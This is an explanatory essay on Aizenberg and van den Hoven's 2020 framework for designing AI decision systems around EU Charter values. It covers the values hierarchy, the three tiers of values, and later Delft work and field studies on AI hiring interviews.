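# Designing for Human Rights in AI: Aizenberg and van den Hoven's Framework

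## What is the framework, and where does it come from?

Designing for Human Rights in AI is a method for designing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that inform decisions about people, such as software that ranks job applicants, prices insurance or directs police patrols. It takes its starting values from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (EU): human dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. Designers work with the people a system will affect to translate those values into specific features of the software and of the organisation that runs it.

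Evgeni Aizenberg and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands set out the method in *Designing for human rights in AI* (2020). Aizenberg was a postdoctoral researcher whose interests, according to his TU Delft profile, ranged from signal processing and biomedical imaging to the ethics of technology. Van den Hoven is a philosopher. They posted a preprint in May 2020, and *Big Data & Society* published the final version that August. They call their proposal a roadmap, which is accurate because the paper contains no trial of the method and they name case studies as the place to start.

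### Two gaps

Aizenberg and van den Hoven wanted to close two gaps. Engineers often build fairness into software without studying the setting where it will be used. People who call for ethical AI tend to stress transparency, explainability and fairness without explaining how to put them into practice.

Their account of the engineers' side draws on Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), whose paper *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* describes five "traps" that researchers can fall into when trying to make machine learning fair. One of them, the formalism trap, is the failure to account for the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness, which no mathematical formula can settle. One difficulty is that the formulas conflict. Journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in American courts, violated one measure of fairness, equal error rates across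 groups. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that its test was equally accurate for each group. Mathematics alone cannot decide between the two measures, because the choice depends on how errors affect people in a given setting. If a program that screens CVs wrongly rejects a candidate, that person loses the chance at the job, while wrongly accepting one gives the employer only a little extra work. In criminal justice, wrongly rating a defendant as high risk can keep that person in jail.

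Selbst and colleagues also doubt that any formula can validly describe fairness. Fairness depends partly on procedure, since firing someone because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may not be, even though the outcome is the same. It also depends on context, because judging which distinctions are wrong in a society requires knowledge of that society. And it is contestable, because legislation, court cases and campaigns change what people count as discrimination, so a programmer who fixes one definition in code has taken a side. Selbst and colleagues do not reject mathematics, but they recommend asking whose problem each definition solves and treating people and institutions as parts of the system being designed.

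A guideline that a bank's lending software must be "transparent" illustrates the gap on the ethicists' side. It doesn't specify whether the bank should publish the code, tell applicants which facts counted against them, or let them dispute the decision with an employee. Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven, in *Ethics of AI*, observe that official guidelines share a small vocabulary (transparency, fairness, responsibility, privacy) but differ widely in the details. Aizenberg and van den Hoven offer their roadmap as a workable version of what the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI called for in its 2019 ethics guidelines.

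### The Delft school

Most of the tools in the roadmap are older than the paper. Batya Friedman and her colleagues began Value Sensitive Design in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, dates its development from the 1980s. Its practitioners distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who do not use it but are affected by it. When a recruiter runs an applicant's CV through hiring software, the recruiter is a direct stakeholder and the applicant is an indirect one.

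Participatory Design has a strong Scandinavian tradition and is more political than Value Sensitive Design. Future users join the process as co-designers, and the guiding principles include equalising power relations and mutual learning, as Maja van der Velden and Christina Mörtberg explain in a chapter that the Delft Design for Values Institute summarises. Aizenberg and van den Hoven take the structure of their process from Value Sensitive Design. They draw on Participatory Design for the view that the people with most at stake, including those designers tend to overlook, should help shape the result.

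Researchers at Delft combined these methods with moral philosophy. Van den Hoven had written in 1997 about privacy and the kinds of moral wrong that information technology makes possible. In 2012 he, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel wrote about "moral overload", which engineers experience when they face more moral demands than they can meet at once. In *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), van de Poel developed a way to turn values into specifications. Two years later van den Hoven, Pieter Vermaas and van de Poel edited a handbook that gathered these approaches under the name Design for Values, with chapters on accountability, democracy, well-being and other values.

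The 2020 paper came out of AiTech, a Delft programme on "meaningful human control", where Aizenberg led the human rights project. TU Delft's *Symposium and opening centre of Meaningful Human Control* (2024) dates AiTech's launch to 2018. Meaningful human control means that people can affect what an automated system does, and so can take responsibility for it. TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* gives the example of Uber fares soaring while passengers flee a terrorist attack, a situation in which somebody should be able to step in. The paper's argument makes little use of the phrase, but Aizenberg and van den Hoven have a similar concern, since they want people to be able to contest what an algorithm concludes about them.

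The Delft school is most distinctive in insisting that a value is more than a preference. Van de Poel notes that some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, but this does not make discrimination morally valuable. Designers therefore cannot accept stakeholders' stated values without question, and neither they nor their clients may simply substitute their own. Van de Poel proposes that values be scrutinized, for example through collective moral deliberation, in which participants look for the reasons behind each value and stay open to values that nobody has mentioned.

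The school's most recent full statement on AI is a chapter by Buijsman and colleagues in a Cambridge handbook on the law, ethics and policy of AI, which the Delft Design for Values Institute announced in March 2025. The chapter divides the work into identifying values, embedding them in a system and assessing whether that worked. Buijsman and colleagues argue that stakeholders' acceptance of a technology does not show that it is morally acceptable, and that the justification has to come from philosophical accounts of fairness, privacy or autonomy. They also want designers to keep checking a system after release, because its effects are hard to predict and people's values shift. Aizenberg and van den Hoven's 2020 paper has much more on deliberation before a system exists than on checking it afterwards.

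### From a value to a requirement

Van de Poel's values hierarchy is a three-level diagram for translating values into design requirements. Values are at the top. Norms, in the middle, are the properties or capabilities that a system should have to support a value in a particular context. Design requirements, at the bottom, are the specific features that implement the norms. These requirements can be technical, but Aizenberg and van den Hoven stress that they can also concern how an organisation works or how people deal with one another.

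Aizenberg and van den Hoven use privacy as their worked example. Suppose a system's stakeholders decide that privacy, in their context, means informed consent to the processing of personal data, confidentiality, and a right to have data erased. The designers then turn these norms into requirements. For informed consent, they specify a positive opt-in, so that the system processes nobody's data without explicit permission. For confidentiality, they specify homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that remain encrypted. They can break each requirement down further, until an engineer knows what to build.

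Anyone can also read the diagram from the bottom up, by asking of each element what it is there for. Van de Poel calls the upward link a "for the sake of" relation, and Aizenberg and van den Hoven adopt his four forms of it. In a system that holds personal data, they might look like this:

1. The lower element is a means to the higher one. Encryption is a means to confidentiality.
2. The lower element is a goal, and achieving it contributes to the higher one. A hospital might aim to halve the number of staff who can open a patient's file, and success would contribute to confidentiality.
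3. The lower element enables the higher one without contributing to it directly. An identity check erases nothing, but it allows a company to act safely on a request for erasure.
4. The lower element removes an obstacle to the higher one. Cutting a forty-page consent form to one page removes an obstacle to informed consent.

People who state which form applies have to give a reason. If someone proposes a right to erasure, the others can ask why it is a means to privacy here, and the answer is recorded next to the requirement.

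The steps down the hierarchy are not deductions, since a person can care about privacy and reject the opt-in without contradicting herself. One reason is that a value can have competing meanings. Van de Poel describes three for privacy and applies them to a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete them after some time. If it is control, users need an interface where they decide who sees what and can later change their minds. If it is "contextual integrity", where information flows only as the norms of a setting allow, the designers must build in rules that let medical data reach a doctor but not an employer. The hierarchy in the 2020 paper mixes these meanings, since informed consent belongs to privacy as control and confidentiality is closer to secrecy. Buijsman and colleagues, working in the same tradition, place quite different norms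 under privacy, including reducing the risk of personal harm and preventing biased decisions.

Even when designers agree on what a value means, setting the numerical requirements at the bottom of the diagram takes a further judgement. Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts a lecture in which Van de Poel specified animal welfare for a hen house. From welfare he derived the norm of enough living space, and from that norm a requirement of at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen. The concept of welfare does not determine that figure. The institute's blogger thought the diagram should have a fourth level for the choice between conceptions of a value, and the privacy case supports that suggestion. Peter Kroes and Van de Poel argued in the 2015 handbook that nobody can measure values objectively in the way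 that physicists measure physical quantities, because values lack a supporting network of well-tested theories. They hoped that technical codes and standards could instead bring designers to a reasonable consensus.

So a completed hierarchy cannot prove that a design is right, but it can help locate disagreement. Van de Poel suggested in his lecture drawing up a separate hierarchy for each stakeholder in a dispute, to see whether they disagree about what a value means, about a norm or about a requirement. Because the steps are loose, designers also have options when requirements conflict. If the opt-in and some safety feature cannot coexist, they can look for another way to specify privacy or safety that still respects the value in question. Van de Poel calls this respecification.

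### Three kinds of investigation

Aizenberg and van den Hoven fill in the hierarchy using the three types of investigation in Value Sensitive Design. In conceptual investigations, the team identifies the stakeholders, the values at stake and what those values might mean in the setting. In empirical investigations, the team discusses these ideas with the stakeholders and explores their needs, views and experiences. In technical investigations, engineers build and evaluate solutions that support the values and norms identified in the other two.

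The order is not fixed, and one pass is not enough. People who try an early prototype may discover a conflict between values that nobody had noticed in discussion, and the team must then revisit its account of the values. Aizenberg and van den Hoven compare this with Agile software development, in which programmers work in short cycles and revise as they go. They think this similarity could help connect the framework to how engineers already work.

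Aizenberg and van den Hoven recommend familiar methods for the empirical part, such as surveys, interviews and observation, along with "value scenarios", which are imagined stories about a technology in use that help reveal misuse and long-term effects. They also draw on Participatory Design, which advises designers to postpone the obvious technical solution to give marginalized people time to propose alternatives, and to notice when a participant goes quiet, because silence may mean that the process has begun to exclude someone.

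Another technique helps a team decide how much of an activity to automate by separating the activity's goal from the value of the practice around it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Aimee van Wynsberghe applied it to robots that lift hospital patients out of bed. The goal is to move the patient safely into a wheelchair, and a robot may do that well. But when a nurse lifts the patient, they also build a relationship, and a patient who trusts her carers is more likely to be honest about her symptoms and take her medication. A specification that covered only the lift would leave out the value of that relationship.

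Each of these methods has a long track record, but the complete process has much less of one. Van de Poel, who has reason to judge the approach favorably, wrote in 2024 that there do not seem to be many good examples of projects that handled several values from start to finish and were then systematically evaluated.

### What the authors add

A typical Design for Values project begins by identifying the relevant values from stakeholders, codes of conduct, the law or studies of likely impact. Aizenberg and van den Hoven instead place dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity at the top of the hierarchy before consulting stakeholders. They take these values from the EU Charter, which they regard as the most widely shared set of values among the member states. Stakeholders then work out what the values require in their own case. This provides some of the moral grounding that the Delft school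 wants, because participants can argue about what equality requires but cannot drop it when it is inconvenient.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven also allow the process to end without an AI system. After the 2018 lecture, an audience member asked whether a designer who cares about hens should be designing a battery cage in the first place, and Van de Poel acknowledged that his approach did not cover that question. Their framework does, at least in principle. If no available design satisfies an important norm, the team can trace upwards from that norm to the values and rights that would suffer. Responsible designers should then accept that introducing AI in that setting would be harmful.

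Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat the rights in the Charter as expressions of moral and social values. They set aside the case law that a lawyer would use to judge whether a system breaches a right, because designing for values may lead to requirements that go beyond current law. For example, Article 8 permits the processing of personal data with the person's consent or on "some other legitimate basis laid down by law". A company with such a basis would not need consent, but its stakeholders could still conclude that privacy in their case requires an opt-in. A company that used the method would still need legal advice, because a hierarchy that satisfies every stakeholder is no evidence that a court would find the system lawful.

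## How do dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity become design requirements?

Aizenberg and van den Hoven arrange their values in three tiers. The first is dignity. The second is freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life, each of which serves dignity. The third is non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and safety, which are more familiar from debates about AI ethics. The lower levels of the values hierarchy are norms and design requirements, which depend on the setting.

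Aizenberg and van den Hoven's ranking of the four values, with dignity at the root, is their own. The Charter's preamble lists the four together as "indivisible, universal values" (European Union, 2016). However, the explanation in *Article 1*, published by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), gives official support for putting dignity at the root. It describes dignity as both a right in itself and "the real basis of fundamental rights". Aizenberg and van den Hoven also move the right to life from the Charter's chapter on dignity to the same level as freedom, because it bears directly on safety.

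| Second-tier value | Charter articles | Concerns about AI | Third-tier values that serve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to life | 2 | Physical harm | Safety |
| Freedom | 6, 8, 11 | Judging people by predictions, profiling without their knowledge | Privacy, transparency |
| Equality | 21 | Discrimination, including against groups the law does not name | Non-discrimination, privacy |
| Solidarity | 34 | Scoring people against a population, job loss | Transparency |

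Privacy and transparency each appear twice in the table, so a team that wants to drop a privacy feature has to consider how this would affect both freedom and equality. The ranking gives a reason for each value, but it does not settle conflicts between values in the same tier. If freedom and equality require different designs, the people involved have to work out what dignity requires, because both values serve it.

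### Three ways to violate dignity

Dignity is hard to define, so Aizenberg and van den Hoven start from what people experience as violations of it. They borrow this approach from *Three Concepts of Human Dignity*, a 2015 lecture by the philosopher Moshe Halbertal. He distinguishes three kinds of violation, and they find an example of each in AI.

Humiliation means putting someone in a state of helplessness or insignificance, or taking away their control over how they present themselves. A discriminatory or unjustified decision does this when the person cannot see how an algorithm reached it. Instrumentalisation means treating someone as exchangeable and merely as a means to an end, as companies do when they collect data on millions of people to sell advertising. Rejection of a person's gift means making someone superfluous by refusing to acknowledge what they contribute or could become. Automation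 can do this to whole communities of workers.

The advertising example is the least developed. A shopkeeper also treats customers as a means to profit, and few people would call that a violation of dignity. The argument depends on the word "merely", but Aizenberg and van den Hoven do not explain what an advertiser would have to do differently, or whether asking for consent would be enough. Their account of humiliation contributes more to the framework. It introduces autonomy over self-representation (a person's ability to present who they are and to negotiate how others see them), which they return to under both freedom and solidarity.

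### Freedom

Article 6 of the Charter guarantees liberty and security of person. This right matters for software that predicts crime or estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Such software typically relies on correlations, so it can rate someone as high risk simply because the police have arrested other people with similar demographics.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven call the wider problem data determinism: judging people by what an algorithm infers they might do or be, rather than by what they have done or intend. The term comes from advisers to the Dutch government. Broeders, Schrijvers and Hirsch Ballin (2017), in *Big Data and Security Policies*, consider data determinism the most extreme result of big data methods and at odds with the presumption of innocence. They also warn that people who have improved their lives may stay in a high-risk category because of an old record. Aizenberg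 and van den Hoven extend the idea to personality tests for job applicants, employee assessments and credit scores.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven also include a person's intentions in the definition, while Broeders and colleagues leave them out. Broeders and colleagues argue that freedom requires distance between citizens and the state, and that people's intentions and emotional lives should have no relevance for the law. A bank or employer that tried to consider intentions would have to find out more about people, who would lose some privacy. The two positions are compatible only if people can choose whether to explain themselves, which is close to what autonomy over self-representation means.

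Lenders had to guess who would repay long before they had computers, so prediction alone cannot be the problem here. Broeders and colleagues accept predictive analysis where there are many similar cases, as in financial fraud, provided officials treat the results as indications and not as facts. The more specific complaint in the 2020 paper concerns the target variable, which is what an algorithm is meant to predict or evaluate. People disagree about what makes a good employee or a creditworthy customer, and the answer varies with the setting. To build a score, a developer has to choose something measurable to stand in for these qualities. If staff cannot contest the score, they can do well only by conforming to the developer's idea of a good employee, and they lose some of their freedom to act according to their own personality.

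Aizenberg and van den Hoven set several conditions for freedom. People must know that a system is profiling them and be able to dispute its reasoning. The burden of proof should fall first on the organisation that operates the system, and the process should leave room for discretion in individual cases. The organisation also owes people a "legible justification", meaning reasons that they can understand and use. A table of statistical weights might satisfy an auditor but be useless to someone whose loan application was rejected. Designers therefore need to work with the people who would contest the decisions to determine what counts as legible.

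The framework derives privacy from Article 8, on personal data. The article requires organisations to process data for specified purposes and gives people a right to see the data held about them. Aizenberg and van den Hoven want stakeholders to agree on which data a task really needs. That could be demanding because, as Broeders and colleagues point out, much of the value of big data comes from reusing information collected for another purpose.

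Article 11, the last article under freedom, protects the right to express opinions and to receive information. It is relevant to hate speech, disinformation, and recommendation systems that may narrow the range of news people see. The paper offers less guidance here, presenting these issues as tensions between stakeholders that the design process should make explicit and try to resolve.

### Equality

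Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, religion, disability and age. Deleting those attributes from a dataset does not guarantee compliance, because other data can act as proxies for them, as postcodes can for ethnicity in a segregated city. Discrimination can also enter through the target variable, the labels attached to past cases, gaps in the data on some communities, and the choice of which facts to include. If a company trains a model on ratings by managers who undervalued women, the model can reproduce their bias even if the data does not record sex.

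Selbst and colleagues argue that no formula captures fairness. Aizenberg and van den Hoven conclude from this that designers need to understand the history of discrimination in the setting, and that the remedy may be to change how the organisation works instead of changing the software.

Profiling can also disadvantage people who share no familiar characteristic. Suppose a talent assessment gives low marks to applicants who pause before answering. They are not a recognised group, they probably don't know they have anything in common, and nobody campaigns for them. Article 21 is open-ended, since it covers "any ground such as" those listed, but it is unclear whether a court would extend it to people who pause. A design team doesn't have to wait for a ruling to ask whether pausing has anything to do with the job.

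Privacy serves equality because an organisation cannot favour or penalise people on the basis of facts it does not have. But the two can conflict. An auditor usually needs data on ethnicity to find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, and a privacy norm might exclude that data. The paper does not discuss this case. Stakeholders would have to decide who may hold such data and for how long.

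### Solidarity

Article 34 recognises entitlements to social security in cases such as illness, old age and loss of employment, and to housing assistance for people who lack sufficient resources. Aizenberg and van den Hoven read it as expressing a responsibility that members of society have to one another, and draw two consequences for AI.

A statistical system assesses a person by comparing her data with those of the people in its training data. If she has lost her job or is raising a child alone, the system records how this compares with the rest of the sample, but not what it has been like for her. The philosopher Anton Vedder called this de-individualisation. The paper's examples include insurance pricing and credit scoring, both of which can reinforce themselves. A poor credit score makes loans more expensive and therefore harder to repay, which lowers the score again.

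The second is job loss. Aizenberg and van den Hoven imagine public transport companies deciding how quickly to replace their buses with self-driving vehicles. A fast replacement may be feasible and profitable, but it would put many drivers out of work at once, and many would be unlikely to retrain for other jobs. A gradual replacement would give employers and workers time to develop training programmes. So the design requirement here might be a timetable rather than a change to the vehicles.

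Aizenberg and van den Hoven acknowledge that the example is simplified. If self-driving buses had fewer accidents than human drivers, replacing the drivers slowly would lead to avoidable deaths, and solidarity would conflict with the right to life. The third tier is also incomplete. None of its four values covers the loss of work, and a company could dismiss every driver while being entirely transparent about it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven leave the list open to additions, and protection against job loss would be an obvious one.

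### Deciding what to automate

Designers can often automate some of the tasks in a job instead of replacing the whole job. To decide which ones, Aizenberg and van den Hoven separate an activity's goal from the value of the practice itself, as in the earlier example of lifting a hospital patient. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, call this the "nature-of-activities" approach and note that most activities have both a goal and value as a practice.

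The 2020 paper applies this to a university that wants software to produce students' study plans. Software could probably meet the goal of choosing courses that fit a student's specialisation, past courses and grades. But a human adviser also gets to know the student, draws out interests beyond her comfort zone and supports her when she is anxious. On this view, those conversations are part of a university's purpose, because universities exist to pursue knowledge in communities that depend on trust.

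The test works best when the two aspects can be separated in practice. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe a robot that collects urine samples from children undergoing chemotherapy. Collecting the sample exposes nurses to toxic chemicals and contributes little to their relationship with the child, so the robot can do it. The nurse stays nearby and remains responsible for passing on the result. Lifting a patient is harder to divide because the nurse builds trust during the lift.

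Student advice could be either kind. If software drafts the plan, the adviser may have more time for conversation. But a student who would never book an appointment to talk about anxiety might mention it while discussing a statistics course, and automating the plan would remove that chance. Students may also differ in whether they want a human adviser. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe accept that some patients reasonably prefer a machine, but add that economic pressure could leave everyone else without a human option. A university that adopted the software would therefore need to keep some advisers.

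### Filling in the lower levels

Stakeholders decide what goes below the third tier. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) describe 14 methods that a team can combine for this work. They expect designers to justify including each stakeholder group, explain why they left others out, and be open about their own values. They also note that values can conflict within one person as well as between groups.

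A call centre that wants to score its employees' performance could combine these methods. The managers who would read the scores are the direct stakeholders, but the scores would also affect employees and customers, even if they never use the software. In interviews, employees might describe what they consider good work and what they fear from a score. The design team could then write a value scenario set two years later, in which employees have learned to end difficult calls early to protect their averages. A prototype would let employees see a score for a week they remember and say whether it seems right. Van der Velden and Mörtberg (2014), in *Participatory Design and Design for Values*, argue that values emerge during such a process and become part of the prototype, so the team should not expect people to state all their values at the start. If employees on temporary contracts stop talking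 when a manager joins the meeting, the team should meet them separately.

One chain from dignity to a requirement might then look like this. It is an illustration, and its last two steps do not come from the paper:

1. Dignity: an employee should not lose control over how her employer sees her.
2. Freedom: she should be able to work in her own way, without imitating an unexplained model of the good employee.
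3. Transparency: she needs to know how the system arrived at her score.
4. Norm: employees can understand and contest a score before it affects their pay or their job.
5. Design requirements: the software lists, in plain language, the calls and factors that lowered the score. A manager with the power to change it answers any challenge within ten working days, and nobody may use the score until then.

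Someone who objects to the ten-day wait can follow the chain upwards and see that the wait protects the employee's chance to contest the score. Ten days is a compromise, and five or fifteen might work just as well.

Applying the chain to a case also shows what it leaves out. Suppose an employee spends forty minutes helping a confused customer and receives a low score because the system measures calls per hour. The records are accurate, so she has no error to correct, but she objects to the target variable. To address her objection, the stakeholders would need another norm, such as giving employees a say in what the score measures, and a matching requirement, perhaps a yearly review with their representatives. Other articles of the Charter support this better than the provisions Aizenberg and van den Hoven selected. Article 27 covers workers' right to information and consultation, Article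 30 protects them against unjustified dismissal, and Article 31 guarantees working conditions that respect their dignity.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven stop at the third tier and argue that any further specification depends on the context. They report no requirements that real stakeholders derived from the four values, and their opt-in and encryption example is also hypothetical. The paper gives reasons for steps like the first three in the chain, but it does not test steps like the last two, where employees and managers would have to agree.

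### When to reject AI

When no proposed design adequately satisfies an important norm, Aizenberg and van den Hoven first recommend trying to invent a better one, since a new design can sometimes remove a conflict that seemed unavoidable. But they warn against the "solutionism trap", the assumption that some form of AI must be the answer. If no suitable design can be found, they say AI should not be used.

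In the call centre, the developers might find that their most accurate model cannot produce reasons that employees understand. They could try a simpler model. If that one were too inaccurate to be fair, the norm on contesting scores would remain unmet, and the developers could see from the hierarchy that this threatened transparency, freedom and ultimately dignity. The company should then not use the score.

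Aizenberg and van den Hoven compare this rule to the certification of cars, aeroplanes and bridges, which must meet safety and accessibility standards. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an engineer cannot relax the standard for a bridge when her design fails it, whereas the participants in a design process write their own norms and can revise them. A company that has already paid for the software has a reason to propose a weaker norm. The written hierarchy would at least record that change, so employees could object to it.

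The rule also compares a system with its norms rather than with what it would replace. Aizenberg and van den Hoven admit that existing human institutions are highly imperfect. If the call centre rejects the score, its managers will keep rating employees by impression, and those ratings may be no easier to understand or contest. A team that applied the rule consistently would have to hold the managers to the same norm.

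## What happened when the ideas were applied to hiring?

The Delft researchers took job seekers as their practical case. The web page for Aizenberg and van den Hoven's project lists job seekers' self-representation under "Designing in practice". Applicants have always tried to influence how employers see them, and hiring software now produces its own profile of them.

Several Delft students took up the problem. Ter Haar Romenij (2020), coached by Aizenberg among others, designed a platform in *Empowering Academic Graduate Job Search* where graduates look for vacancies by the tasks a job involves. TU Delft's *Empowering job seekers with effective self-representation* connects the platform to self-representation because the way it represents a person's preferences determines which vacancies she sees. Kedem (2021), in *How Can Socio-Technical Systems Design Approaches Ensure Autonomy in Hiring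 Practices?*, proposed combining Design for Values with systemic design, which begins by widening the problem and studying how stakeholders relate to each other. Another student project, *Enabling job seekers' self-representation in job application*, produced an interactive CV that stays online while employers screen it, though the student had time to study only the job seekers' side.

The most detailed account is a master's thesis by van der Ploeg (2021), *The Meaning in Hiring*. He took the idea of autonomy over self-representation from the 2020 paper and discussed the project with Aizenberg. His client was HelloMentor, an organisation that connects students with mentors in technology companies.

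### Mock interviews and false reports

Van der Ploeg studied video interviews in which applicants record answers to preset questions and software grades them for a recruiter. The applicant doesn't see what the recruiter sees. The recruiter could watch the recording, but Van der Ploeg argues that recruiters are usually too busy and trust the tool. So neither is in a position to notice that the software has misunderstood an answer.

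Van der Ploeg began by interviewing two human resources (HR) professionals and two recent job seekers from his own network. Both job seekers felt that employers had let them show who they were. All four cared less about skills, which a test can check, than about whether applicant and employer wanted the same things from the work. But both job seekers had degrees and were looking in a tight labour market. Van der Ploeg suspected that people applying for high-volume jobs with few special requirements would have much less room to represent themselves.

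None of the four had come across AI in hiring, so he needed to give people something to react to. Value Sensitive Design helped less here, because its practitioners seldom use prototypes to discover what people value. He also thought it did not account for AI systems that keep adapting, which can come to support or harm different values as they change. He added a second framework, which his supervisor Niya Stoimenova was developing for such systems. In it, the designer states a purpose, uses existing evidence to choose a way of looking at the problem, builds a prototype and watches what people do with it. The designer then uses whatever values emerge, wanted or unwanted, to shape the next version.

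Seven people aged 24 to 27 took part, six of them designers. Van der Ploeg tailored the questions to jobs they wanted and played the AI, using synthetic voices and an animation like a voice assistant's. The interviews were deliberately provocative. After a single answer, participants were told that the system had enough information to decide. They were also told that it would alter their faces and voices to limit recruiters' bias. They got 20 seconds (later 60) for answers that needed much longer, and one question was repeated as if the system had not received their answer.

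The next day he sent each participant a report he had written to misrepresent them. Each report contained an unexplained percentage score, garbled quotations, an unflattering still from the video and a Myers-Briggs personality profile with no analysis behind it. One participant had spelled out "TNO", the name of a Dutch research organisation, which appeared in the transcript as "They know".

The interviews mostly confused people, while the reports made many of them sad or angry. Five of the seven participants said it was hard to convey meaning and personal values to the system. They could not ask questions or steer the conversation, and they missed having an interviewer who would notice their nerves and put them at ease. Because the study was designed to misrepresent people, it shows what they mind about being misrepresented but not how often real products do it. One participant partly recognised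 herself in her report, although van der Ploeg had made it up. This is awkward for the framework, which relies on people to contest false conclusions about themselves.

He then designed a process in which the software shows applicants its interpretation of their answers and lets them correct it before scoring them. Recruiters still interview those who pass. He tried this version on three design students, two of whom had taken part before. They answered three ordinary questions, such as how they would handle a disagreement in a team, and then edited a transcript and an interpretation of what they had said. They liked having control over the interpretation, but felt that the written words had lost much of their meaning without tone and gesture. The feedback also came too late to help them with the next question. They valued being able to retry an answer, and one thought the assessment was better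 than a manager looking at a CV for five seconds.

The thesis ends with three requirements for AI interviews:

1. Applicants get feedback during the interview, so that they can tell whether they have understood a question and adjust their next answer.
2. Employers and tool makers manage expectations. Applicants learn how an AI interview differs from a human one, and recruiters learn how reliable the system's grades are.
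3. Applicants can escalate a problem to a human. This has to be possible during the AI interview or directly afterwards, because many applicants never reach a later round.

In the values hierarchy, these are closer to norms than to design requirements, because a developer would still have to decide who reviews a disputed interpretation, how quickly, and what that person may change.

Van der Ploeg acknowledges the limits of his work. He used a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach), almost all of them highly educated. He interviewed no tool makers, and no company implemented the result. Because he played the AI himself, he could not study what happens when software turns a person's answers into numbers, or test the second framework on the kind of system that led him to add it. He also did not involve participants as co-designers, which he attributes to practical limitations. This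 is a serious omission in a test of the 2020 roadmap. He also started from one value, so the thesis cannot show how stakeholders would weigh dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity against each other.

### A rejection that did not happen

Halfway through the thesis, van der Ploeg concludes that anyone who wants to make sure that AI does no harm to autonomy over self-representation should "currently not use AI systems in hiring". The project might have stopped there under the 2020 paper's rule for rejecting AI, but he went on to design a system.

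One of his reasons was that HR departments are under such pressure that they will use AI anyway. Even if that prediction is right, it doesn't show that an AI interview respects applicants, and a rule against harmful systems would have little force if popularity excused them. His better reason was that nobody has ever had complete control over how others see them, in human interviews or anywhere else. He therefore changed his goal from fully protecting self-representation to restoring a balance of power between applicant and recruiter. This is a reasonable reading of the rule, which requires a design to satisfy a norm adequately. But the outcome then depends on who decides what is adequate, and here the designer decided alone.

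The brief had also made it unlikely from the start that the project would reject AI. Van der Ploeg wanted to reduce the harm "without completely closing the door to AI technology", and his stated purpose was a strategy for HR departments that use AI. A team can only apply the rule if its client would accept a hiring process without AI. The rule also requires a second decision at the end. His three students did not like the revised version, and the feedback requirement called for a system that could hold a meaningful conversation, which he considered a hard problem with no good technical solution. He left that requirement to tool makers and did not return to the question of whether employers should wait until someone had met it.

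### Can software measure teamwork?

Aizenberg, Dennis and van den Hoven (2023), in *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments*, approached the problem from the theory of measurement. Their paper is conceptual desk research with no new data. They argue that AI assessments inherit four assumptions from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental attributes with tests:

1. A person's attribute is stable across time and contexts.
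2. It has a true value, which psychometricians define as the average score the person would get under all acceptable test conditions.
3. Any variation between measurements is error.
4. A numerical scale can represent the attribute meaningfully.

These assumptions work well for lifting a weight. If someone lifts 40 kilograms on Monday and 42 on Tuesday, it is reasonable to treat both results as variations around a real level of strength. Teamwork is different, according to Aizenberg and colleagues, because its meaning depends on the setting and the people involved. A nurse who speaks up in a crisis and stays quiet in a planning meeting may be a good colleague both times. An assessor who averages the two loses information an employer would want. The definition of teamwork also risks becoming circular, because if nobody defines it independently of the test, it comes to mean whatever the test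 measures.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven illustrate the consequences with two versions of a job interview. Michelle, an employer, asks Paul what he thinks makes for healthy teamwork. He describes how he and his colleagues filled in for each other when several fell ill during the pandemic. In a face-to-face interview, she can ask what he means and he can correct a wrong impression. In the AI version, he tells the same story to a camera. Software analyses his words, voice and facial expressions and scores him for teamwork, willingness to learn and conscientiousness. If the scores don't put him near the top of the ranking, Michelle may never hear the story.

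Aizenberg and colleagues conclude that it is scientifically and morally unacceptable to impose a fixed, non-negotiable score for such attributes. They want employers, job seekers and others to work out what an attribute means in a particular job before anyone chooses how to assess it. Employers can still measure an attribute if it fits the four assumptions. Otherwise, the employer and applicant need some way to negotiate its meaning, and technology could support their conversation.

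The argument applies equally to a paper questionnaire, as Aizenberg and colleagues acknowledge, so it is not an objection to AI as such. The scenarios also present the human side favorably. Michelle has time and listens well, whereas an employer with thousands of applicants may not speak to Paul at all. Aizenberg and colleagues admit that human interviewers make unfounded assumptions too, and that high-volume hiring puts applicants' needs in tension with employers' resources, but they don't resolve that tension.

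### Interviews that answer back

Both Delft works describe interviews in which nobody replies to the applicant. Large language models, which learn to produce language from vast amounts of text, have since made spoken conversation with software practical. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested interviews of this kind in a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent followed the recruiters' interview guide, tailored its responses and gave applicants a chance to ask questions. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision.

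These are the high-volume jobs where van der Ploeg expected self-representation to suffer most. Yet 78% of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI. Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of those assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a human, and the AI group was 17% more likely to be in the job after a month. Both groups reported similar stress and comfort, and applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination about half as often. In the current version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) find no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the partner firm after the study, but he and Henkel had registered their design in advance and the firm had no part in the analysis.

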